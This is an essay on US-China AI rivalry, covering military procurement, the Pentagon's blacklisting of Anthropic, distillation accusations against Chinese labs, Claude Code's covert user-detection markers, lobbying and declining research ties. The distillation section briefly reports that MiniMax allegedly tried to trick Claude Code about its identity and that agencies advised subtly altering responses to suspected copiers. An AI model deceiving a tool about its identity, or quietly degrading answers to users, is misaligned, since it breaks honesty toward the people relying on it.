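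The Wire China's *China’s Military-Civil Defusion* (2024) reports that the phrase "military-civil fusion" has become rarer in major policy documents, and that some listed Chinese companies now obscure the name of a state fund that invests in technology with military uses. McFaul and colleagues think the policy's goals are unchanged. Embarrassment abroad is a likelier explanation for this reticence than a fading of the policy. CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China’s Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) noted that American officials had used military-civil fusion to justify a broad range of policies. A company that advertised its part in the strategy therefore risked trouble.

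An army can also use a company's work without asking. Contractors have installed DeepSeek's models for the PLA, and they could do so without DeepSeek's help because anyone can download the models. Researchers linked to the PLA built a military chatbot on Llama, an openly released model from the American company Meta. Meta said this broke its terms. Days after the news came out in November 2024, Meta opened Llama to American defense agencies.

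### From Project Maven to the 2025 contracts

In 2018 an American AI company could still turn the military down without much trouble. The Pentagon had started Project Maven the year before to find people and vehicles in drone video with machine learning, and Google was helping. About 4,000 Google employees signed a letter demanding that the company leave the project, and around a dozen resigned. Google announced that June that it would not renew the contract, and the government did not blacklist the company. Google then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

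Others did attack Google, partly over its work in China, where it had opened an AI laboratory in Beijing in 2017. In the New York Times in 2019, the investor Peter Thiel accused the company of working with China while refusing to help the US military. Thiel had co-founded Palantir, a data company that later became one of Maven's main contractors.

The companies then dropped their objections to military work, though no law required them to. OpenAI ended its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024. Anthropic began offering Claude to defense and intelligence agencies through Palantir that November, and Google removed its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025. In June 2025 senior figures from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir took commissions as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. A month later the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up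 to $200 million each.

The four contract ceilings total $800 million, more than all the Chinese contracts with a published price in the CSET study combined. The comparison is rough, because actual spending may fall below the ceilings and the PLA keeps many contracts secret. Still, a Chinese analyst going by public contracts would have at least as much reason to call American companies arms of the state as an American analyst has to call most Chinese companies that.

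### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26. Within about a day of the deadline, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply classified systems.

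On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered it removed as soon as practical, and within 180 days.

Hegseth had made the two designations under separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. Her ruling also stopped two wider measures: a ban by Trump that covered the whole government, and an order in which Hegseth forbade military contractors to deal commercially with the company at all (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter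 Claude to stop it from doing work the contract allowed (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

Anthropic was able to refuse the Pentagon's terms, and the Pentagon neither seized the model nor made the company change it, so this was not quite conscription. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) describes the dispute as a failed negotiation over a customer's terms. Any customer may go elsewhere, but the Pentagon could also label Anthropic a danger to national security, which most customers can't do to a supplier. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It has a motive to overstate the figure, but other companies must now expect to lose more than one contract if they refuse.

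The case also shows a difference between the US and China. Anthropic argued with the defense secretary in public, took him to court and won one of its two cases. It is hard to imagine a Chinese AI company doing the same to the PLA. Officials in Beijing could easily miss this difference if they noticed only how the appeal ended. Or they might notice both rulings but decide that what matters to them is whether American forces get the technology, which Anthropic's competitors supply.

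### Early access to new models

Companies also gave the government access to unreleased models voluntarily at first. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed, test their models before release. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare analysis published in October, described the result as licensing in practice.

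China had moved earlier, requiring developers since 2023 to submit many public AI services for review before launch. Much of that review concerns political content.

A government has good safety reasons to test a powerful model before the public can use it. But a month of exclusive access to a model that is very good at hacking could also help a spy agency, and outsiders can't see how the government is using that time. Other countries may therefore see a safety measure as preparation for an attack, even if the officials involved are only looking for faults.

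### Blacklists and the distillation charge

Each government has also acted on the belief that the other's companies serve the state. Under a 2021 law, the Pentagon publishes a list of Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list after the section that created it. Asia Times reported that the Pentagon had designated Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD as companies that support the PLA. Alibaba denies being a military company. Listed companies lose access to American defense contracts. That matters little to a Chinese retailer, but the label can also deter investors and partners.

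The law's definition is broad enough to cover a company that contributes to China's defense industry through military-civil fusion, even if nearly all its customers are civilians. By a similar test, every American laboratory with a Pentagon contract would be a military company. The American blacklists also omit many real military suppliers. McFaul and colleagues found that the vast majority of the newer vendors and research institutions in their data were not under US sanctions.

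The most serious recent accusation concerns distillation. In September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that the companies extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, in millions of exchanges. They allegedly got around geographic blocks through a gray market of middlemen known as "transfer stations", and shared bulk-bought subscriptions among teams of developers. MiniMax allegedly also tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into believing it was a MiniMax product.

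The agencies wrote that the six had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". That is a much weaker charge than acting on orders, since a government can know about and tolerate what its companies are doing without having ordered it.

They also called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, a claim that is hard to judge from the amounts they gave. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so 10 billion tokens of answers from another model, for example, would be less than 0.1% of that. But the final stages of training, in which a model learns to reason and follow instructions, use far less text, so 10 billion tokens could matter a lot at that point. Distillation may well have saved these companies months of work, even if it doesn't explain most of what their models can do.

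China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusations were groundless. A spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026) reported that the foreign ministry also called the accusations unfounded and a smear.

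The two governments disagree less about distillation than their language suggests. Both accept it as a legitimate research technique. The American agencies object mainly to the scale and the disguised access, and the Chinese commerce ministry's statement did not address the disguised access.

The agencies advised American companies to share intelligence about suspects and to "subtly alter responses" to them, so that the copied answers would be worth less. This would make the companies' customer security part of national defense. It also gives honest users in China reason to wonder whether they are getting proper answers from American models.

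### Claude Code and the Alibaba ban

Anthropic bars Chinese companies and the foreign entities they own from using its models, according to *Alibaba Prohibits Employees from Using Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026). Programmers in China used Claude Code anyway, through middlemen and virtual private networks. In March 2026, Anthropic quietly added a feature to detect them.

In late June, developers found that Claude Code was checking details such as the computer's time zone and use of proxies, and hiding markers in the prompts it sent to Anthropic's servers, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026). An Anthropic employee called the feature an experiment to counter unauthorized resellers and distillation. In a letter that month, Anthropic had accused Alibaba of the largest known distillation attack on its models.

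Alibaba classified Claude Code as "high-risk" software, banned it at work from July 10, and told employees to use its own coding tool, Qoder (Shen, 2026, *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns*). On July 8, a vulnerability database affiliated with China's industry ministry warned that Claude Code had a "security backdoor" that could send users' locations and identifying details to Anthropic without their consent (CBS News, *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*). The database told users to uninstall the affected versions or upgrade to one without the code. Anthropic responded that people in China were never supposed to be using the product (Chow, 2026, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code 'backdoor' risks*).

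Anthropic was trying to stop what it saw as theft, and Alibaba was avoiding software that secretly reported on its users. Neither needed a government order to do so. Alibaba also had its own product to promote, so security may not have been its only motive.

When the Chinese warning came out, the Pentagon was already removing Claude from its own systems, which was hard to reconcile with any view in Beijing that Anthropic was simply an arm of the American state. Officials in both capitals had similar worries that a company on the other side of a dispute could change how its software behaved without telling the people who depended on it.

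### China as a lobbying argument

American technology companies have cited competition with China as an argument against antitrust action since at least 2018. That April, a journalist photographed the notes of Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, at a congressional hearing. They included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021, twelve former security officials signed a letter warning that antitrust bills would harm the United States in its contest with China. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organizations funded by or linked to technology companies. The AI Now Institute, which collected these examples, points out that Beijing was tightening antitrust enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent at the time.

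AI companies adopted the same argument. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman, later OpenAI's chief executive, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. According to Transformer, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against a California safety bill in 2024 by warning that the bill would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, including in its case for looser copyright rules on training data. Scale AI, whose chief executive told Congress that China was outspending the United States on AI, won a $249 million defense deal in 2022.

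The companies disagree about how to respond to the threat from China. Anthropic has cited the threat to argue for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia, long before the spy allegations about its chief executive, argued that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Each position suits the company's business fairly well. A company mentioning China is therefore weak evidence that the threat is serious, because the company would probably mention it either way.

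Some companies have given up revenue for their position. When Anthropic cut off Chinese-owned customers in September 2025, an executive estimated the lost revenue at the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Accepting that loss suggests some conviction, although the rule also made it harder for rivals to copy Anthropic's models.

A threat can be real even if the people warning about it make money by doing so. The PLA is buying more AI. It published 1,039 AI-related contract notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. Xi has urged it to speed up, and the drones off Taiwan are real. Transformer, which strongly criticizes the story of a US-China AI race, grants that some of the people who tell it have legitimate concerns. Transformer's funding doesn't obviously explain its criticism, since its main funder has also backed CSET and the RAND Corporation, two of the research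 groups that Transformer thinks shaped Biden's chip controls.

The reply supports some of the companies' requests better than others. If the PLA is adopting AI quickly, the Pentagon has a reason to buy good models too. It is much less clear why the PLA's use of AI should affect whether Facebook keeps Instagram, or whether a developer in California has to test a model for dangerous abilities. Both governments had military and industrial plans of their own, so the companies didn't invent the rivalry, but they helped extend it to questions that had little to do with China.

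### Staff, customers and partners

Once a government treats a company as a strategic asset, it starts to care about the nationality and location of the company's staff. For years, Microsoft let engineers in China help maintain Pentagon cloud systems, while Americans with security clearances supervised them and entered their commands. ProPublica revealed this in July 2025 and reported that the supervisors often lacked the skill to tell whether a command was harmful. Within days, Microsoft ended the arrangement for Pentagon systems, without anyone having to show that a particular engineer had done something wrong.

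Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist who had worked on Claude, chose to leave Anthropic for Google DeepMind in the autumn of 2025. He wrote that about 40% of his reason for leaving was strong disagreement with Anthropic's statements about China, which the company had called an adversarial nation. Google also sells AI to the Pentagon, so he seems to have objected to the language more than to military contracts. He is only one person, but critics of decoupling worry about this kind of loss.

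Customers outside China have also lost access to Claude. Trae, a coding tool from the Chinese company ByteDance, stopped offering Claude in November 2025, which affected programmers in other countries who used it. In the United States, the Pentagon's designation forces contractors to keep Claude out of their defense work.

US universities have also ended research partnerships with Chinese companies and universities. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology ended its collaboration with iFlytek in 2020, a few months after the US government put the company on the Entity List over its role in surveillance in Xinjiang. After a congressional report in September 2024 criticized federally funded research with Chinese institutions, the University of Michigan ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and the University of California, Berkeley, ended one with Tsinghua University.

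Those suspicions had some basis, since Shanghai Jiao Tong won 15 of the military AI contracts in the CSET study and Tsinghua won seven. The contracts don't show that the American partnerships contributed to that work. McFaul and colleagues want universities to keep the harmless collaborations and drop the dangerous ones, but their data show how hard it is to tell them apart. East China Normal University, which a widely used Australian database rated "low risk", won five of the PLA's contracts, including one for navigation software for unmanned vehicles.

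## How far ties between American and Chinese researchers have weakened

Most measures of the ties between American and Chinese researchers have fallen since about 2019. Joint AI research has held up better than student numbers, and several of the declines have causes other than government policy. The measures are rough. Universities usually announce the end of a partnership, but most ties are informal, such as a coauthored paper or a graduate student who moves to California and stays, so they have to be estimated from databases of papers, enrollment records and surveys.

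### Joint AI papers through 2021

*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence for AI. It uses nearly 2 million AI papers published from 1990 to 2021, plus another 1.2 million that cite them, and records the countries where the authors worked. It compares the number of papers two countries wrote together with the number expected if each kept roughly its real number of international papers and partner countries but chose its partners at random. The expected number is the average across 500 random networks generated for each year. The paper makes the same comparison for citations.

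Raw counts of joint papers favor big countries. In 2021, French researchers wrote 198 AI papers with Italians and 52 with Tunisians, but papers with France made up almost 15% of Tunisia's international papers and only about 5% of Italy's.

The number of AI papers that American and Chinese researchers write together has grown since the 1990s, but more slowly than the number expected by chance. Gallo and his colleagues found that, by this measure, the two countries had been drifting apart since the 2000s. Researchers in the two countries also cite each other less than their overall citation rates would predict.

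The number of American-Chinese papers can grow while falling further below what random pairing would produce. As an invented example, suppose the world's researchers write 10,000 international AI papers in a year, each with authors from two countries, for a total of 20,000 author places. Americans fill 6,000 of the places and Chinese researchers fill 5,000. Random pairing would produce about 6,000 × 5,000 ÷ 20,000 = 1,500 American-Chinese papers, but the actual number is 1,200, or 80% of that. Some years later there are 40,000 places, and Americans fill 12,000 and Chinese researchers 14,000. The number of joint papers has doubled to 2,400, but that is only 57% of the 4,200 that random pairing would now produce.

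Stanford University's AI Index reported in 2023 that the United States and China wrote more AI papers together than any other pair of countries. Britain and China, the next pair, wrote well under half as many. Gallo and colleagues also find that the United States and China have led by raw count since 2008. The AI Index also reported that the number of US-Chinese papers grew by only 2.1% from 2020 to 2021, the slowest rate in at least a decade.

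From 2017 to 2021, the United States had unusually strong research ties with 46 countries, while China had them with 17, mostly neighbors or old friends such as Pakistan and Vietnam. Ties counted as unusually strong if the number of joint papers was at least two standard deviations above what chance would produce.

Britain and Germany have grown closer to the United States in research and further from China. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel have grown closer to both, so Gallo and his colleagues think knowledge can still pass between the two through these countries. India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan have moved toward China and away from the United States. Taiwan and South Korea have done so even though they depend on American military support, so a country's research partners are a poor guide to its political loyalties.

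The same data suggest that politics doesn't explain the whole gap between the United States and China. By this measure, most of the largest producers of AI research are drifting apart, even within the European Union, where France and Germany have no strategic quarrel that would explain it. A more likely explanation is that large research countries increasingly work with smaller ones that are just entering the field, which makes ties between any two large ones look weak. The American-Chinese gap also opened more than ten years before Washington began its campaign against Chinese influence in research, so that campaign can't have started it.

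### Counts after 2021

The AI papers in that study predate the chip controls of October 2022, and newer counts are less complete. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) covers 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences up to mid-2024. The numbers of papers and authors both reached record highs in 2023, so a count of joint papers from these years means little unless compared with the total.

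Collaboration between American and Chinese researchers appears to have changed little at NeurIPS, the biggest machine learning conference. Wired's Will Knight found that 134 of 4,497 papers in 2024 had authors at both American and Chinese institutions, compared with 141 of 5,290 in 2025. The share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%, which could easily be chance.

The balance within joint teams has changed more. *China Is Closing in on the U.S. in Leading International Science* (SCCEI China Briefs, 2026) summarizes an analysis of nearly 6 million papers from all fields whose authors worked in two countries. Among those who led American-Chinese teams by conceiving, designing or supervising the research, the share based in China rose from 30% in 2010 to 45% in 2023. An American who leaves such a team today is therefore more likely than in 2010 to lose access to work directed by someone in China.

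A falling count of American-Chinese papers would not by itself show that the two countries' rivalry was responsible. International collaboration has weakened more widely:

- On papers funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American agency for medical research, the share with any foreign co-author peaked at 34.1% in 2018 and had slipped to 31.9% by 2023, according to *International Research Collaboration Supported by the U.S. National Institutes of Health*.
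- *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (2026) examined 76,338 papers in the journal PLOS ONE by authors from countries where English is not the main language. By 2025 their odds of having a co-author from an English-speaking country were 36% lower than in 2019, and most of the fall came after 2022.

The release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022 may have contributed to the decline in co-authorship, because researchers in China and other non-English-speaking countries who can polish a manuscript with software have less need of an American co-author to do it. This explanation is only a guess, though it fits the timing of the decline.

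### The China Initiative and its effects

The most rigorous studies avoid this problem by comparing scientists who had Chinese partners with similar scientists who had partners elsewhere. They cover investigations by funding agencies and the related China Initiative, which the Justice Department ran from November 2018 to February 2022 to stop economic espionage.

In practice the initiative often pursued professors for failing to disclose Chinese affiliations on grant applications. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the initiative openly investigated about 150 academics and brought criminal charges against about two dozen. The best known was Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT. Federal agents arrested him in January 2021, and his laboratory closed. A year later prosecutors dropped all the charges.

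The NIH began its own inquiries in 2018 and had investigated at least 214 scientists by July 2021. About 90% of the cases involved China. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on medical and life scientists. It compared 35,140 laboratory heads who had written papers with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 whose foreign co-authors were all from other countries. It tracked both groups from 2015 to 2021 to see whether the gap between them changed after the investigations began.

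After 2018, the scientists with Chinese ties published about 2% fewer papers than expected from the comparison group. For someone who publishes six papers a year, that is about one fewer paper every eight years. Citations to their work fell by about 10%. The study can't show whether the work got worse or other scientists became less willing to cite it.

Several details suggest that the investigations caused the decline. The two groups followed similar trends until 2018, and the gap between them began to change in 2019, before the pandemic. The decline was larger in fields that depended more on NIH money or on Chinese partners. Scientists at universities with no publicly known investigation lost about as much as those at universities that had one, so the fear seems to have spread well beyond the people under suspicion. In interviews, scientists said they were reluctant to start projects with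 Chinese institutions because any mistake in the paperwork might attract investigators. Some had lost access to equipment and graduate students. Papers with other countries did not make up for the losses on joint papers with China.

A second study includes engineers and computer scientists, who matter more for AI. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares 6,926 American-based scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013 with 13,685 matched scientists who had collaborated only with researchers in other countries. After 2018, those who had worked with Chinese colleagues received 17.5% less federal research money a year than the others. By the end of 2021, 8% of them had stopped publishing, compared with 5% of the others. The departures were concentrated in engineering,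 computing, mathematics and physics.

Many scientists responded by changing topics, and on average they kept their federal funding. But switching did not protect younger scientists, scientists of Asian descent or those in the most sensitive fields. The data measure how much funding scientists won, so part of the loss may reflect grants they never applied for.

The survey by Xie and colleagues supports that possibility. Between December 2021 and March 2022, 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities responded. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% now wanted to avoid applying for them. Of all respondents, 65% worried about collaborating with China, 72% did not feel safe as researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Yet 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

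These figures are probably too high for the whole population. The sample was not random, and frightened people had more reason to answer. Xie and his colleagues warn that both main sources of bias exaggerate the initiative's effects. People who think about leaving also may not leave, and Xie's team found that the number who had returned to China was very small compared with the number who stayed.

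American universities have kept hiring computer science professors of Chinese descent. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) identified 1,078 of them in the United States, about half of whom had started their jobs since 2018. The study treats the shortage of longer-serving professors as a sign of damage, but that inference is weak because a fast-growing profession always has many recent hires, and a list of current professors leaves out everyone who has left.

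### Students and visas

Student numbers show the clearest decline. American universities had 254,458 students from China in 2025–26, including recent graduates in temporary jobs, according to *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students* (2026) from the Institute of International Education, which compiles the standard annual count. That is almost a third below the peak of 372,532 in 2019–20.

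Most of the decline in Chinese students at US universities has been among undergraduates. In *中国赴美留学少了一半，全球首次大降温，最新门户开放报告数据惊人* (2026), an analysis of IIE figures, the Chinese business site Huxiu calculated that the number of undergraduates had fallen by half from its peak and the number of graduate students by 17%. Graduate students matter more for research ties because they work in laboratories and write papers. The share of Chinese students studying mathematics or computer science also rose, from 11% in 2012–13 to about 23% in 2025–26, and their number more than doubled to roughly 59,000.

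About 11,000 Americans studied in China in 2019, but the number later fell below 2,000, according to US-China Education Trust figures reported in *Can science bridge the US-China trust gap?* (Chen, 2026). IIE's newest count, for 2024–25, is 2,700, up 54% from the year before. Even after that increase, there are more than 90 Chinese students in the United States for every American student in China. If study abroad teaches people how people in another country think, the United States is gaining much less of this knowledge than China is.

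American visa policy has been erratic. A 2020 proclamation barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to military-civil fusion. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. Within three months Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome.

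The newest measures apply to all foreign students. In July 2026 the administration issued a rule that would limit a student's stay to four years, less time than many doctorates take. A federal court blocked it on September 14, before it took effect. In October the government proposed charging universities $70,000 for each foreign graduate who takes a temporary job in the United States through the Optional Practical Training program, and another $30,000 for an extension. *赴美留学生正在减少，多国学子开始转投中国* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix, describes these events and cites a survey of American universities in which 95% said that foreign students would probably consider other countries if Optional Practical Training ended.

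### Where AI researchers choose to work

Chinese AI researchers already established in the United States have mostly stayed. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, traced 100 leading Chinese researchers who had been at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still were. When Meta announced its superintelligence team that June, seven of the first 11 members had come from China.

The larger change is among researchers who never leave China. Damien Ma's earlier talent tracker, which followed researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, found that the share working in China rose from 11% in 2019 to 28% in 2022, while the share working in the United States fell from 59% to 42%. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, his newer Carnegie Endowment study with Binyi Yang, finds that both countries are extending their lead over the rest of the world. *China overtakes the US in elite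 AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reported that by September 2026 more elite AI researchers worked in China than in the United States.

In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution examined the careers of about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution.

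Some researchers still move back to China. Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision specialist at UCLA, left for Beijing in 2020 and now runs an AI institute at Peking University. Yao Shunyu, a young researcher, left OpenAI for Tencent in 2025. He is not the physicist of the same name who left Anthropic for Google. Researchers who move back can bring knowledge of American thinking to China, but few Americans go to China and return with knowledge of it.

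### Chinese limits on travel and information

Beijing has also made contact harder. In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States. The authorities feared that travelers might reveal secrets or that Washington might have an executive detained and use the case in negotiations. The second fear had some basis, since Canada had arrested Huawei's finance chief at American request in 2018. Also in March 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

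A year later, according to the Financial Times, China barred two founders of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while officials reviewed the company's sale to Meta. Manus had already moved from China to Singapore. The travel ban may discourage other engineers from selling companies to Americans or working for them.

Foreign scholars also have trouble getting information out of China. In 2023 the Chinese government widened its counter-espionage law to cover documents and data "related to national security", and CNKI, the main Chinese database of academic papers, cut off foreign subscribers from part of its collection. American specialists now have to travel to China to read some of the material they could once read at home, and the law makes such trips look riskier.

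China has encouraged foreigners to come while discouraging its own AI experts from going abroad. Xi offered in 2023 to invite 50,000 young Americans over five years, and in 2025 China introduced a visa for young foreign science graduates. The advice against travel probably harms ties between researchers more than these measures help them, since it applies to the few hundred people who know the most about Chinese AI.

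### The proposed rule on federal research money

The US government is considering a much larger restriction. In May 2026 the White House's Office of Management and Budget proposed rules for federal grants that would give political appointees more power over which research gets money. The rules would also apply a restriction across the whole government modeled on the Wolf Amendment of 2011, which forbids scientists to use NASA money for bilateral work with China. China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026) reports that scientific groups think the proposal could effectively stop federal funding for joint work with leading Chinese universities.

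China Daily belongs to the Chinese state and has an interest in the story, but many Americans share the concern. The proposal drew nearly 500,000 public comments. The Washington Post analyzed 50,000 of them and found that at least 88% opposed it. About 6% supported it, mostly in copies of one form letter. People who comment on federal rules are not typical of the public, so this is better evidence of scientists' views than of voters' views.

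Steven Kivelson, a physicist at Stanford, told China Daily that Chinese laboratories lead the world in much of the experimental work on the materials he studies, and that he needs to talk directly with the people doing it. The proposed rule would not exclude his current partners' institutions, but he expects that this may change. His case also illustrates something supporters of the rule tend to overlook, which is that cutting ties with a rival who is ahead in a field protects less knowledge and gives up access to more.

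The government planned to put the rule into effect on October 1. According to McLean's *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say* (2026), a bipartisan stopgap funding bill blocked it until December 11, and it was still only a proposal in early December. Congress has separately discussed banning the use of federal research money for work with certain Chinese institutions. Peng's *Science in the crosshairs* (2026) describes how that news alarmed academic publishers.

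### The sanctions dispute at NeurIPS

AI conferences have become part of the dispute between the US and China because many are run by American organizations, which have to obey American sanctions. In 2019 the IEEE, an engineering society, stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals. It reversed the decision within a week, after Chinese scientists protested and the Commerce Department clarified the rules.

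NeurIPS had a similar dispute in March 2026. The conference said in its new handbook that it could not provide services such as peer review to organizations under American sanctions, and it linked to a database that included Huawei and Tencent, Wired reported. The China Association for Science and Technology, an official body that represents scientists, responded that it would stop paying for scholars to attend and would no longer count papers at the 2026 conference when evaluating researchers for funding. NeurIPS soon narrowed the restriction to a much shorter list, used mainly against terrorist and criminal groups, and blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers.

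An overcautious reading of the law led to a threatened boycott of NeurIPS, the field's most important meeting, even though neither government had ordered the organizers to exclude anyone. The organizers could repair the mistake quickly only because they needed Chinese researchers, who write a large share of the papers.

Visa problems also weaken ties, in less visible ways. NeurIPS added a second site in Mexico City in 2025, partly because many researchers had trouble getting into the United States. Having two sites let more people attend, but a Chinese student in Mexico City can't chat in person with an American at the San Diego site.

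### How much of the decline is due to policy

Policy is probably the main reason why US-based scientists with Chinese partners lost citations and federal funding relative to comparison groups after 2018. The pandemic hit the comparison groups too, so it can't explain the whole difference. It may explain some of it, because China kept its borders nearly closed until January 2023, longer than most countries, and that would have hurt scientists with Chinese partners most. The true effects of policy may therefore be somewhat smaller than the estimated losses of 10% of citations and 17.5% of federal funding. But the decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, which suggests that the effects of policy are still substantial.

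The pandemic better explains the fall in the number of Chinese students. About 70% of the loss since 2019–20 came in the first two years, when flights were scarce and consulates closed. But the numbers kept falling after travel resumed, while the number of Indian students in the United States grew quickly for several years. By then, families in China had other reasons to hesitate, including a weak economy, the cost of American degrees, better universities closer to home and American hostility. But security policy targeted graduate students in sensitive fields, and the biggest loss was among undergraduates.

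China's growth is the best explanation for where AI researchers work. Xie and colleagues found that the number of young scientists returning from the United States to China each year had risen to four or five times its 2005–2010 level by 2018, and to five or six times in most fields by 2021. Roughly three-quarters of the increase therefore came by 2018, before the China Initiative could have had much effect. Chinese universities and companies could offer more money, better colleagues and higher salaries.

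The growth of Chinese AI research also makes ties look weaker from the Chinese side. In 2025 China produced about 36% of the world's AI papers and the United States 12%, according to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025). At those shares, if one in ten American papers had a Chinese co-author, only about one in thirty Chinese papers would have an American one. Chinese researchers would meet fewer Americans through their work than they did when the two countries published similar numbers of papers, even if no partnerships had ended.

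These causes also strengthen each other. A professor in Ohio who feared an investigation in 2005 had few attractive laboratories to move to in China. By 2020 there were dozens, so the same fear could push more people out. American policy has therefore become more damaging. The grant rule would be harsher than anything Washington has tried. If it takes effect, joint papers that depend on federal money should drop sharply while privately funded ones continue, which will make it much easier to tell how much of the decline American policy has caused.

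## Whether personal contact reduces misjudgment between rival powers

The decline in joint papers and student numbers makes war more likely only if those ties used to help Americans and Chinese judge each other correctly. Contact can give people better information about a rival. It can also make them like the rival's people more, or give them ideas that they then press on their own government. These effects can occur separately, though defenders of exchange often treat them as one. For example, a student can come home from Beijing liking her classmates without understanding the Chinese army any better.

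Contact can also improve what people know about a rival without changing how the two powers act. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe 2026), a study for the US Army War College, recounts how the American psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who spoke Russian, visited the Soviet Union and found that people there had a distorted picture of America that was "curiously similar" to the American picture of them. Bronfenbrenner published his findings in the summer of 1961. That August, East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, and within weeks both superpowers had resumed nuclear tests.

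### Pugwash and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The best evidence that contact can affect policy comes from the Pugwash Conferences, which have brought together scientists from rival countries to discuss nuclear weapons since 1957. Soviet and American scientists had almost no chance to do this before. The conferences' best-known success is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to defend their whole territory against nuclear missiles.

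The idea behind the treaty came from American scientists, some of whom had concluded by the early 1960s that missile defenses would make both countries less safe. If one side built them, the other's cheapest response would be to add warheads until it could overwhelm them. Defenses would also favor the side that struck first, because it would then have to stop only a weakened retaliation. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) describes how the American government chose such experts' ideas as its basis for negotiating with Moscow.

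In January 1964 two American physicists, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, presented the argument at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India. Mikhail Millionshchikov, a senior figure in the Soviet Academy of Sciences who headed the Soviet delegation, was deeply skeptical. He met American scientists again that year in smaller, informal groups. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* (Rani) reports that two Americans who saw him before and after these meetings thought the meetings had made him more sympathetic. *Arms Control Physics* (von Hippel 1989) recounts that he and Lev Artsimovich, who ran the Soviet fusion program, then helped persuade their government.

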